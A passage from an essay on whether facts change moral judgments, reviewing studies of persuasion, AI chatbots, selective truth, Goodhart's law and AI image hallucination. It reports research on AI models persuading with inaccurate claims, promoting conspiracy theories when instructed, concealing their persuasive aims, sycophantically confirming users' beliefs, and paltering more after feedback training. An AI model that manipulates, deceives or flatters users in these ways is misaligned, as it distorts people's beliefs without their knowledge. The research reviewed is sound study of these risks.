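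More recently, an instructor surveyed 122 students at a Catholic university before and after a course that presented both sides of the death penalty debate. Their average score on a factual test rose from 49% to 64%. Their opposition to the death penalty, measured by adding up answers to 11 questions, rose slightly, from 30.3 to 32.5. The study had no comparison group. The course also covered arguments about retribution and the morality of executing people with mental illness, so some students may have changed their minds because of a moral argument. All the semester-long studies face this problem to some degree, because it is hard to teach about the death penalty for months without discussing whether it is right.

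A more direct approach is to ask supporters of a policy whether they would still support it if a particular factual belief turned out to be false. In a 1991 Gallup poll, 76% of respondents favoured the death penalty. When the pollsters asked the supporters to suppose that new evidence showed the penalty did not deter murder, support fell to 52%. By their own account, about a third of supporters were relying on deterrence.

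Ellsworth and Ross (1983), in *Public Opinion and Capital Punishment*, found less willingness to change among 500 residents of Northern California, of whom 59% supported the death penalty and 31% opposed it. Respondents generally said their attitude would not change if they were wrong about deterrence, and they tended to endorse every reason that favoured their own side. Ellsworth and Ross concluded that the attitude might express how people see themselves politically rather than come from the reasons they give. If so, refuting a reason would do little to change the attitude, even for someone who had offered that reason sincerely. The Gallup figures also call for some caution, because people who say they would change their minds are only predicting what they would do.

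Marshall may have been too quick to say that facts cannot affect retributive views. Clarke, Lambert and Whitt, in *Executing the Innocent*, argue that wrongful executions undercut retribution directly, since an innocent person does not deserve to die. People can still believe that murderers deserve death, but that belief gives them a reason to care whether courts convict the right people. The evidence on whether this argument persuades anyone is mixed. In a 2001 experiment by Lambert and Clarke, an essay on innocence reduced support for the death penalty, while one on deterrence did not. But among the 122 students, those who answered the questions on innocence correctly were no more opposed than those who got them wrong. Some of them may have accepted that any court system will occasionally make mistakes.

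### When the moral judgment comes first

In all these studies, researchers changed a belief and looked for a change in moral judgment. Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, looked for an effect of moral judgment on belief. They asked people how wrong an act was in itself, regardless of its results, and what results they expected. The more immoral people thought the act was, the less good and the more harm they expected from it, both in invented dilemmas and on real issues such as capital punishment. The link was stronger among people who had stronger moral convictions or thought they knew more about the subject.

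Such a correlation could have several explanations, so Liu and Ditto also ran an experiment. Participants read an essay arguing either that capital punishment is inherently moral or that it is inherently immoral. The essays contained nothing about costs or benefits, but they changed readers' beliefs about both.

People who come to see executions as wrong may therefore also come to believe that executions don't deter, even if no one told them so. This would help explain why Ellsworth and Ross's respondents agreed with every reason on their own side. Factual anchors can also help people catch false beliefs that no one stated to them. Someone persuaded by a friend's or chatbot's moral argument alone may pick up such beliefs, and checking everything the persuader said would not reveal them. The person would have to check their own current beliefs.

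### Values people refuse to trade

Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, studied values that people say they would not trade for any benefit, however large. A person might hold, for example, that nobody should cause the extinction of a species for any reason. Baron and Spranca proposed that such values come from rules about what one may do, not from estimates of how much harm would result. People who hold them tend to care less about quantity, so destroying one species seems about as wrong as destroying several. They also tend to get angry when somebody proposes a trade.

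Someone who would oppose clearing the forest if it posed any risk to the insect has no reason to reconsider when the estimated risk falls from 40% to 10%.

Baron and Spranca also found that people with protected values tend to deny that they face a trade-off. Such a person may insist that the development wouldn't bring the town any jobs anyway. An independent employment forecast could count against this factual claim. Correcting it probably wouldn't change her verdict, but she would then have to admit that following her rule means giving up jobs.

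Some of these refusals are less firm than they sound. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, found that some people gave up the claim that a value was absolute after thinking about counterexamples. A woman who says that no benefit could justify losing a species might hesitate if the species were a parasite that blinds children. She may realize that her value is less strict than she thought without learning anything new about the world.

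### Telling a changed value from a changed belief

Facts seem to change moral judgments most readily when a person's view rests on the belief being corrected and the correction is large. Republicans who learned how many immigrants work and speak English fit that description, as do the death penalty supporters who told Gallup that deterrence mattered to them. Judgments based on what someone deserves or on a protected value change less, unless the fact shows that the principle doesn't apply. When a judgment stays the same, it is hard to tell why. The fact may be irrelevant to that person, or relevant but too small to change the judgment. She may have revised a standard to keep her conclusion, or she may never have had a reason that facts could affect.

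When a judgment does change, most of these experiments can't show whether people's values changed along with their beliefs. Grigorieff and colleagues found that their statistics also improved people's general view of what immigrants bring to the country. New policy views could follow from that broader belief without any change in what participants care about, or they could reflect greater sympathy for immigrants, and the survey answers might look the same either way.

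To tell a change in belief from a change in values, a researcher would have to ask people for both their estimate and their standard, before and after giving them the information. Suppose the woman in the forest example puts the risk of extinction at 10% and would accept anything up to 25%, so she supports the development. After reading a survey, she raises her estimate to 40%. If her limit is still 25% and she now opposes the development, only her belief has changed. If she still supports it and says she could accept a risk of 50%, her values have shifted too. With the jobs still worth +10, losing the species now counts as −20 for her instead of −40. A researcher who recorded only her verdict would conclude in this second case that the survey had no effect.

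Rovelo and colleagues come closest to this design because they looked at what people find acceptable as well as their attitudes. But people may not have had a limit in mind before a researcher asked for one. The woman might make up 50% on the spot to justify a view she already held. Asking her for a limit before she sees the survey, and holding her to it afterwards, would at least let her see the change.

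## How conversation with AI changes beliefs and moral judgments

Telling people the true share of immigrants in their country barely changes the immigration policy they want, but a ten-minute chat with an AI language model can shift political opinions a good deal more. In experiments reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with 19 models instructed to win each person over to a particular policy. On average, the conversations left agreement with the policy 9.4 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, than among people whom no model had tried to persuade.

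Whether factual anchors are any help here depends on how much of that shift came from changed beliefs and how much from changed values.

### Persuading with many claims

Hackenburg and his co-authors randomly varied the models' instructions. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, while models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6, the largest effect of any instruction. Moral reframing (arguing for a policy in terms of values the listener already holds) and deep canvassing (listening without judging and exchanging personal stories) both did worse than the instruction only to be persuasive.

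These results suggest that information persuades better than moral appeals. But moral reframing tries to connect a new policy to values the listener already holds, so its poor result is little evidence of how well a model could change the values themselves.

The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was told to supply information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. (Another AI model checked the claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.) The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but persuaded people no better. Accuracy may have fallen because a model that has to keep producing claims runs out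 of sound ones.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues and were paid to research them for about eight hours, but AI still moved people's views 4.6 points further than they did. Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After the coaching, they were still 4.1 points less persuasive than the AI.

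The AI wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the team held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error under two points either way.

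### Why the number of claims does not settle it

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims they made accounted for 89% of the variation in how much they persuaded people. This evidence doesn't establish that people changed their minds because they learned facts.

The researchers did not vary the number of claims by itself. Slowing the AI down also shortened its messages and gave people more time to think of objections. A long message full of statistics usually has other content, such as an appeal to fairness or a choice about whose interests to discuss. A model that makes 30 claims about jobs may raise someone's estimate of how many jobs a development will bring, or it may make jobs matter more to them. Either change would increase their reported support for the development.

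Some evidence suggests that the claims themselves persuade people. When the 2026 team included both the number of claims and the number of words in the same statistical model, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion. Participants' ratings of the slowed-down AI also fell most for the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned from it, and about half as much for how well it understood them.

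Even if more claims do cause more persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues say they cannot tell why from their data. Each claim might add a little. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular person. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. The explanation affects what a fact-checker can achieve. If each claim adds a little, refuting one should undo its share of the effect. If only one argument persuaded a person, refuting the others would achieve nothing. And if the length of the list impressed her, she may have forgotten most of the claims by the time anyone refutes them.

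The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false. Participants could have checked the claims afterwards, but checking 37 claims at five minutes each would take about three hours, compared with about 14 minutes for the conversation itself.

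Much of the effect also fades. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of it remained after a month. In the later work, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, and by then the researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. Opinions formed without much thought tend to fade faster, yet AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did. This is some evidence that AI doesn't succeed only by rushing people.

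### Conspiracy theories

Experiments on conspiracy theories show what an AI conversation does to beliefs more directly than experiments on policy support, because support for a policy also depends on values, while whether the moon landing was a hoax is a question of fact. In the best known of these experiments, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*) had 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered with evidence. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect remained two months later.

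Many psychologists had expected that talking to an AI would not weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* describes their view that these theories meet psychological needs, so people who want to believe them will ignore contrary facts. In the Science News article *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, the psychologist Robbie Sutton said that the needs were still there after the conversations. Most participants also still believed their conspiracy theory, though less strongly.

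*Just the facts*, an experiment with 1,297 people, compared eight versions of the dialogue to find out which feature mattered, and the effect survived most of the changes. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) report in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* that such tests have identified relevant facts and evidence as the key feature. The AI's evidence also worked on people who thought they were talking to a human expert, so they were not simply deferring to a machine.

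The method has held up in later studies. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, extended it to beliefs long central to prejudice against Jews. Costello, Rabb and their co-authors tested it on breaking news in two experiments, one in the days after the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the other in the days after the 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. Discussing their own theories about these events with an AI lowered participants' belief in them by about seven points out of 100, compared with chatting with an AI about something else. In both experiments, a fact sheet listing what was known lowered belief by only a point or so.

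That last comparison makes it less clear that facts are what matters, because the AI responded to what each person had said and the fact sheet did not. After the assassination attempt on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the AI relied less on facts and logic than it had with older theories, and spent more of the conversation pointing out how little anyone knew yet and asking people what evidence would change their minds. Belief fell by about as much as it did after the Kirk assassination, when there was more evidence to discuss. Evidence seems to help a good deal, but so does having a person or an AI respond to one's own reasons.

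The longer-term results were mixed. Two months after the first assassination attempt on Trump, people who had had the debunking conversation were less likely to think that the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden. In the Kirk experiment, a similar follow-up about a mass shooting found no significant difference.

The same technique can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each of them to an AI that argued for or against it. In the first of four experiments, arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6. But the debunking AI produced more changes of 40 points or more, so the truth may have had some advantage.

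This experiment came close to running the voting-machine test's secret swap on real people. On average, participants' beliefs moved in whichever direction their AI argued, so talking to the AI was a poor way to tell whether it was misleading them. In a later experiment with newer models, all allowed to invent evidence, the effect depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.2 mostly declined to promote the theories, and belief fell by 14 points even when the model was instructed to raise it. Three models from other companies raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

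Two changes limited the increase in belief. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut it by about two-thirds and left debunking about as effective as before. Some increase remained, partly because a model can mislead with true claims. Correcting the false claims after the conversation left people believing the theory less than they had at the start, which suggests that beliefs acquired from an AI remain open to evidence. But the correction came from another AI conversation, after the researchers had told people that the first one misled them. This gave people a reason to doubt everything they had heard in the first conversation, including claims that nobody had refuted.

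None of this shows that changing a belief changes a value. After the Kirk assassination, the debunking conversations made people less inclined to believe in a plot but had no effect on their support for political violence. That support was already around 12 on a 100-point scale, so it had little room to fall.

### Moral ratings that moved toward the middle

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* comes closest to testing whether a chatbot can change moral judgments themselves. Yue Teng and colleagues, at the University of Hong Kong, asked 53 people to rate eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). Participants rated each act before and after a five-minute conversation with a chatbot. The chatbot discussed the act and tried to shift the rating for four of the acts,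 and talked about something neutral, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets, for the other four. Forty-seven participants rated all the acts again about two weeks later.

| Conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
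| Neutral topic (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The chatbot seems to have moved people in both directions, and the changes lasted. But it argued for leniency when someone's first rating was above 5, for strictness when the rating was below 5, and for a randomly chosen side when it was exactly 5. It therefore nearly always pushed people toward the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to move anyway.

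Suppose a man's settled view of the manager is about 6, but on any given day he might say anything from 4 to 8. If he first says 8, his next answer will probably be lower, and if he first says 4, it will probably be higher, an effect called regression to the mean. The chatbot would have argued for leniency in the first case and strictness in the second, and would seem to have persuaded him in both even if he had ignored it. The flat averages for neutral conversations don't rule this out, because high ratings may have drifted down while low ones drifted up.

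Teng and colleagues answer this by also splitting the neutral-topic ratings at 5. Immediately after the conversation, those ratings had not changed on either side of 5, while the ratings that the chatbot had argued about had changed on both. This is a good but incomplete answer for the immediate effect. Someone who has just spent five minutes on cats and dogs probably remembers the rating she gave, whereas someone who has been discussing the manager has had to think about him again and might have become less extreme without any persuasion.

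The reply is weaker for the two-week effect. After two weeks, neutral-topic ratings that had started above 5 had also fallen, which the team attributes to regression to the mean. The ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about where they were, which the team takes as a sign that the persuasion lasted. But because the neutral-topic ratings fell while the others held steady, the two sets had moved closer together since the conversation. To show a lasting effect, the team would need to compare the whole change from first rating to last, with the neutral-topic ratings split at 5, which they do not report. A future experiment could avoid the problem by randomly choosing the direction in which the chatbot tries to move each rating.

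Even if the effect is real, participants may have changed how they pictured the facts rather than what they valued. The chatbot's instructions mixed ethical considerations with factual ones. To make people stricter, it was told to bring up foreseeable harm, the duties of a role and who else the act affected. To make them more lenient, it could bring up the pressure the person was under, what he didn't know, and whether the damage was reversible. Each scenario was one sentence long, so participants had to imagine most of the story. Someone who comes to picture a manager who knew little about his relative's work may judge him less harshly while holding the same view of nepotism. Nobody can check that picture against the facts, because the manager is fictional. Ratings of deserved punishment also changed much less consistently than ratings of immorality.

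The chatbot had instructions never to reveal which way it was pushing. Participants rated it about as likeable and convincing as the neutral chatbot, and Teng and colleagues infer that they didn't notice the influence. But someone can find two chatbots equally convincing and still notice that one keeps making excuses for the manager. Asking participants what they thought the chatbot was trying to do would have been a better test. If they really didn't notice, the change would be suspect by Ammann's standard even if every argument was sound, since people can't slow or stop a process they are unaware of.

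### Ordinary conversations

In all these experiments, researchers told the AI which way to influence people, but most people who talk to a chatbot are asking for help with something. Sharma and colleagues studied such use in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They counted a conversation as having severe potential to distort beliefs if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion or presented invented information as fact. Severe potential to distort value judgments meant that a user systematically left moral decisions to Claude.

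Severe potential for distorted beliefs was rare, but at the rate the team found, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with that potential. In 0.048% of conversations, the team found signs that users had actually adopted a distorted belief, but it found no case of an actually distorted value judgment. This difference could easily mislead, because distorted values may be harder to detect in conversations. A user who has come to believe that the police are following him may mention what he has done about it, while a user whose values have shifted may not know it, and if she later regrets it, she has little reason to tell the chatbot.

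When Claude distorted users' beliefs, it most often did so by agreeing too readily with what they already thought, and seldom by making things up. Often the belief was about what another person was thinking or feeling. Those are factual questions, but they are hard to check, and there is usually no record to consult. The best evidence may come from asking that person.

In the conversations about values, by contrast, users asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was abusive, and Claude judged people based only on the user's account. It called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and sometimes told users to leave them. Such judgments depend partly on facts that the user may have left out or misunderstood. A friend who knows both people might correct those facts, but the user would still have to decide how much bad treatment is too much, a decision she had left to Claude.

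Most of these figures measure only potential. Sharma and colleagues point out that a doctor also has the potential to mislead a patient but may never do so. The data also belong to the company that makes the chatbot, and Claude models did the rating. When the team compared these ratings with human ones, over 95% were within one level, but the scale has only four levels, from none to severe, so this allows a fair amount of disagreement. The team published its rating instructions, but outsiders would need access to private conversations to repeat the work.

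Users may not object to these conversations. In a separate set that users had rated, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that relied on ratings to find harmful conversations would tend to miss these, and one that trained its models on the ratings could make such conversations more common.

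## How true facts can mislead through selection

The most persuasive models in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments tended to be less accurate, so a fact-checker with enough time could have caught some of their errors. But people can also persuade by choosing which true facts to report, and a fact-checker checking each fact would find no errors.

### A prosecutor who never lies

In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Kamenica and Gentzkow showed that such selection can work even on a judge who knows it is happening. In their example, 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge considers a wrongful conviction and a wrongful acquittal equally bad, so she convicts when guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full result.

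Suppose that the culprit left blood of a type that three people in seven share, and the prosecutor tests defendants only for blood type. Out of 100 defendants, all 30 guilty ones match. So do three-sevenths of the 70 innocent ones, which is another 30. The probability that a defendant who matches is guilty is therefore

$$P(\text{guilty}\mid\text{match})=\frac{1\times 0.3}{1\times 0.3+\tfrac{3}{7}\times 0.7}=\frac{0.3}{0.6}=0.5$$

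That is just enough for the judge, who convicts all 60. She acquits the other 40, knowing that they are innocent.

| Evidence (100 defendants) | Guilty convicted | Innocent convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Blood type only | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| A test that is never wrong | 30 | 0 | 100 |

The judge gets 70 verdicts right with the blood test, the same number as if she had acquitted everybody without hearing any evidence. The prosecutor can't raise her average estimate of guilt, which stays at 30% (60% of defendants at 50% and 40% at zero), but he can control how her estimates are spread. Clearing 40 people loses him no convictions, since she would have acquitted them anyway. If the test matched more innocent people, a match would mean less than a 50% chance of guilt and she would convict nobody.

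The example assumes that the judge knows how many defendants are guilty, which test the prosecutor ran and how often innocent people match. It also assumes that the prosecutor can find a test with exactly the error rate he wants, and that the judge convicts when guilt and innocence are equally likely. If she required slightly more than a 50% chance of guilt, he would get slightly fewer than 60 convictions.

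Kamenica (2019) notes that this kind of analysis applies to people who understand how the information was produced and respond rationally. Most people know less than this judge. If she wrongly believed that only one in ten innocent people had the culprit's blood type, she would put the probability of guilt at 81% after a match, even though the prosecutor had told her nothing false.

The same arithmetic applies to the woman deciding about the forest, who opposes the development when the risk to the insect is above 25%. Suppose she initially puts that risk at 40%, and the developer commissions a survey that never raises a false alarm but misses the danger half the time. In 100 such cases, the survey would raise the alarm in 20 and find no sign of danger in 80. The insect would die out in 20 of those 80 cases, or exactly 25%, so if she supports the developer when the risk is exactly at her limit,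 she supports him in 80 cases out of 100. With a perfect survey she would support him in 60 cases, and with no survey she would support him in none. The developer gains this support without changing her values or misreporting any result.

### Accurate headlines about vaccines

News readers rarely know how the stories they see were chosen. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated how much stories on Facebook had reduced Americans' intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine. They first showed thousands of survey participants headlines from 130 stories about vaccines, according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024). The more a headline suggested that the vaccine was harmful to health, the more it lowered participants' intention to get vaccinated. The researchers used these results to predict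 the effect of 13,206 links that circulated widely in early 2021, then combined each prediction with the number of people who saw the link.

CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* reports that unflagged stories casting doubt on the vaccine lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 2.28 percentage points per user, about 46 times as much as the 0.05 points for falsehoods that fact-checkers had flagged. A flagged story did more damage each time someone saw it, but flagged stories received only 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views.

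The most viewed of these, from the *Chicago Tribune*, began "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine". It drew 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all flagged stories combined. The article said the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who saw the headline probably never opened the article. To judge whether the death was evidence against the vaccine, they would have needed to know how many healthy people die in any two weeks without being vaccinated.

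The 46-fold difference is an imperfect comparison of true and false stories. Fact-checkers don't check everything, so some unflagged stories may have been false. Flagging may also have helped keep the number of views of flagged stories low. The estimates concern whether people intended to get vaccinated, not whether they did.

Other experiments have found weaker effects. In *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, de Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues (2022) found that reading one piece of true or false information about vaccines did not significantly change people's willingness to be vaccinated. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, also concludes that misinformation has a small average effect on intentions. These findings can fit with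 the Facebook estimates, because an effect too small to show up in one experiment can add up across roughly 233 million American users. The 2.7 billion views come to about 12 per user.

### Choosing what to measure

Somebody has to decide which facts to collect before anybody can select some for a headline. A building firm that records only cases of heatstroke may have accurate figures on heatstroke and none on the pay its crews lose when foremen send them home. People who rely on those figures will tend to argue about heatstroke. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in education. Political pressure puts the focus on standardised test scores, which may all be correct, but policy debates are then about raising them, and nobody states a shared aim such as helping children become creative.

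The choice of questions matters in the same way when somebody tries to find out what people value. Edelman and his co-authors point out that there are infinitely many possible comparisons, so a researcher has to pick a few, and needs some idea of what values are to choose them. To learn whether someone values integrity, for example, it helps to ask about telling the truth when a lie would be kinder. A council that asks residents only about jobs and house prices will hear nothing about the insect, even if every resident answers honestly.

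Measures can also become less informative when people act on them. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Goodhart's Law* (Parker, Parsons and Azevedo) quotes Strathern's 1997 version: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. For example, the number of recorded heatstroke cases could become less informative if the building firm paid a bonus to the site with the fewest.

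- **Regressional:** The winning site was probably lucky as well as careful, because choosing the lowest count also selects for chance.
- **Extremal:** A count that reflects safety reasonably well at most sites may mean something different at the extreme. Zero cases may mean that nobody kept the log.
- **Causal:** Head office narrows its definition of heatstroke, which lowers the count without making anyone safer.
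- **Adversarial:** Foremen who want the bonus discourage dizzy workers from reporting it.

In all four cases the published total could match the log exactly.

People may even start to care about the measure itself. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes a couple who wore Fitbits on holiday with friends, refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily goal. Nguyen defines value capture as what happens when someone whose values are rich or still forming meets a simplified version of them, often a number, and adopts it unchanged until it dominates their decisions. This can happen without people noticing any change in what they believe they value. An academic may still say that she cares about truth and understanding, but judge each of her articles by its citation count.

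Using a number as a tool does not count as value capture. Someone might follow a step count for a few months, then ask whether she feels better and drop it if she doesn't. Nguyen also grants that capture can be voluntary and sometimes worthwhile, as when people buy Fitbits for the motivation. His main objection is that institutions design measures to be easy to count and compare, so the measures fit individual lives badly.

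It can be hard to tell value capture from a sensible response to incentives. A student who chooses the highest-ranked law school may simply know that employers look at rankings. The United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, is a better example of value capture because a high score brought no concrete rewards. Its committee published the ranking with a long report on how much the ranking oversimplified. Nguyen, citing the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, writes that governments largely ignored the report and became very invested in their rank.

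### When an AI system makes the selection

An AI assistant's answer about the forest depends on which sources it retrieves, how it ranks them and what it leaves out. The selection can be one-sided without anyone intending it, for example because of how a company trained the system. The user also knows less than Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge, who knew which test the prosecutor had run. If somebody secretly swapped the assistant for one that reported only studies favourable to the developer, a user could check each claim against its source and never find out. Checking claims one at a time therefore doesn't test whether the selection is one-sided, even when the user does it without AI.

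Robertson extended the courtroom example to a judge who is especially averse to convicting an innocent person. Persuasion worked less well on her, and the prosecutor's best strategy depended on knowing exactly how averse she was. An assistant may also have this kind of information about its user, because people often tell chatbots what worries them and what would change their minds.

*Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) found that Google's AI-written overviews appeared for about 97% of the queries collected, and that an answer with many references does not necessarily draw on a wide range of sources. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) compared five search systems on 11,000 real queries and found that different systems could give different sources, summaries and framing for the same query. Biases in the choice of sources grew stronger when the systems wrote their answers. Those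 queries dated from around 2018 and were mostly requests for information, so the results are limited evidence about moral disputes.

*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) tested contested questions and found that Google's AI Overviews and its Gemini chatbot sometimes took a side, for example on whether to restrict meat consumption to reduce global warming, even if the summary went on to present both sides. Earlier research reviewed in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) found that AI answers tend to follow the bias implied in the question. A resident who asks why the development is a good idea may therefore get an accurate list of its benefits and nothing else. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) cites work in which AI summaries of social media discussions changed readers' sense of what the majority believed.

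These audits mostly measured answers rather than their effect on people's decisions. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) comes closer to measuring that effect, using a marketplace test of how often people decided badly after talking to an AI assistant. The test covered four habits: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with selected truths. Before the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of its answers, paltering and unverified claims did similar harm. Afterwards, the estimated loss associated with paltering rose from 0.49 to 0.89 on the paper's scale, making it the most harmful of the four. The result comes from one artificial setting, but it suggests that training a model to please people can make its selective truths more damaging.

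### Remedies for selection

The prosecutor got his 60 convictions because only he could order tests. A defence lawyer with the same power would use it after every blood match, since the judge would otherwise convict her client. The losing side would always have a reason to order another test, so in this model testing would continue until the judge knew the truth. Real tests cost money, and one side may have much more of it. Opponents can also overlook the same thing. A developer and a conservation group could argue for a year about jobs and the insect without mentioning that the building work might pollute a family's well. Two chatbots told to argue opposite sides might both leave out the well if they rely on the same search results.

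Another remedy is to fix the questions in advance. Medical journals require researchers to register a randomised trial before enrolling anyone, which makes it harder to change the question once the results are in. But Kamenica and Gentzkow give trial registration as an example of a setting that fits their model, in which the prosecutor also commits to a test in advance and reports the result honestly. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Brady v. Maryland*, real prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, but that does not help if nobody ran the test that would have produced it.

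Questions set in advance work better when the person making the decision chooses them. Before opening an assistant, the woman could write down that she wants to know the risk of extinction, how anyone estimated it, and how many of the jobs are permanent. She could then check whether the answer left any of these out.

Random samples limit selection in a different way. Suppose there are 20 equally good studies of the insect, and eight of them find that it would die out. An assistant could accurately summarise five of the other 12. If the woman instead drew five studies at random, the chance that she would miss all eight is

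$$\frac{\binom{12}{5}}{\binom{20}{5}}=\frac{792}{15{,}504}\approx 5\%$$

She would need a complete list compiled by someone other than the assistant, and she would have to draw the sample without the assistant's help. A random sample would also reproduce any bias in the list. If the developer had paid for most of the 20 studies, he would probably have paid for most of the ones she drew.

With the full record, she could find anything the assistant left out, but only if she or somebody she trusts has time to look. Facebook users could have opened the article about the doctor, and governments could have read the report behind the Human Development Index. The record also contains only what somebody chose to measure. If nobody has tested the family's well, the first sign of trouble may be that the water tastes odd.

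## Direct observation when AI processes what is seen

A family that tastes its own well water has evidence that no software has processed. People see most distant events through cameras, whose sensors turn light from the scene into numbers that software then turns into a picture. Someone who forms a belief from the picture may feel that she has seen the event for herself, even if some of the detail came from other pictures used to train the software.

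### Recovering a scene from too few numbers

A sensor records less than the scene contains. Most colour cameras, for example, measure only one of three colours at each pixel, and software estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels. Mathematicians call this an inverse problem, because it means working back from a measurement to whatever produced it. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, write the measurement as

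$$y=f(x)+e$$

where *x* is the scene, *f* is what the sensor does to it, *e* is noise and *y* is the recording.

Suppose that a scene has two pixels and the sensor records only their total brightness, which is 10. The scene could be an even grey, (5, 5), or a bright spot beside a dark one, (9, 1). Both fit the recording perfectly. A learned model, meaning software fitted to a large collection of past images, has to choose between them by how common each was in that collection:

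$$\frac{P(9,1\mid 10)}{P(5,5\mid 10)}=\frac{P(9,1)}{P(5,5)}$$

If the collection held 95 even greys for every five bright spots, a model that always outputs the likelier scene will output (5, 5), the even grey. It will be right 95 times in 100 but wrong whenever there is a bright spot. That is fine for holiday photographs but much less so for evidence, because people often look at a scene to find out whether something unusual has happened.

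A model can also hedge by answering (7, 3), which is wrong for both scenes, but only by 2 per pixel. Iagaru and colleagues show that no method can guarantee a smaller error, because when two scenes fit the same measurement, any single picture must miss at least one of them by at least half the distance between them. However, hedged pictures look blurred, and camera buyers generally want sharp pictures.

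Some details that an AI invents in a picture can be detected by checking the picture against the original recording. Suppose the recording contains only the sum of two pixels, and that sum is not 12. Anyone who still has the recording can reject a picture with the pixels (9, 3), because they add up to 12. But if the AI adds 4 to one pixel and subtracts 4 from the other, the sum stays the same, so checking against the recording can't reveal the change.

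The same thing happens with satellite images. Iagaru and colleagues studied software that makes images from the Sentinel-2 satellites four times sharper in each direction, which means producing 16 values from each recorded one. When they altered a sharp image so that buildings in good condition appeared to be in poor condition, the low-resolution version hardly changed. No software could determine the buildings' condition from that version alone. An aid worker checking a village for damage might get a crisp picture whether or not it showed the buildings' true condition. When the team tried to remove a group of houses altogether, the low-resolution version did change, so people could trust a sharp picture consistent with that version to show that something was there.

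Another of their experiments separates the effects of gaps in the measurement from those of gaps in the training data. They trained networks to sharpen blurred handwritten digits, leaving every 1, 3 and 4 out of the training images. With no noise in the measurements, the network restored even the omitted digits almost perfectly. When noise meant the measurements no longer determined the image, the networks began to produce false details, and one turned a 4 into a 9.

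### Phone cameras

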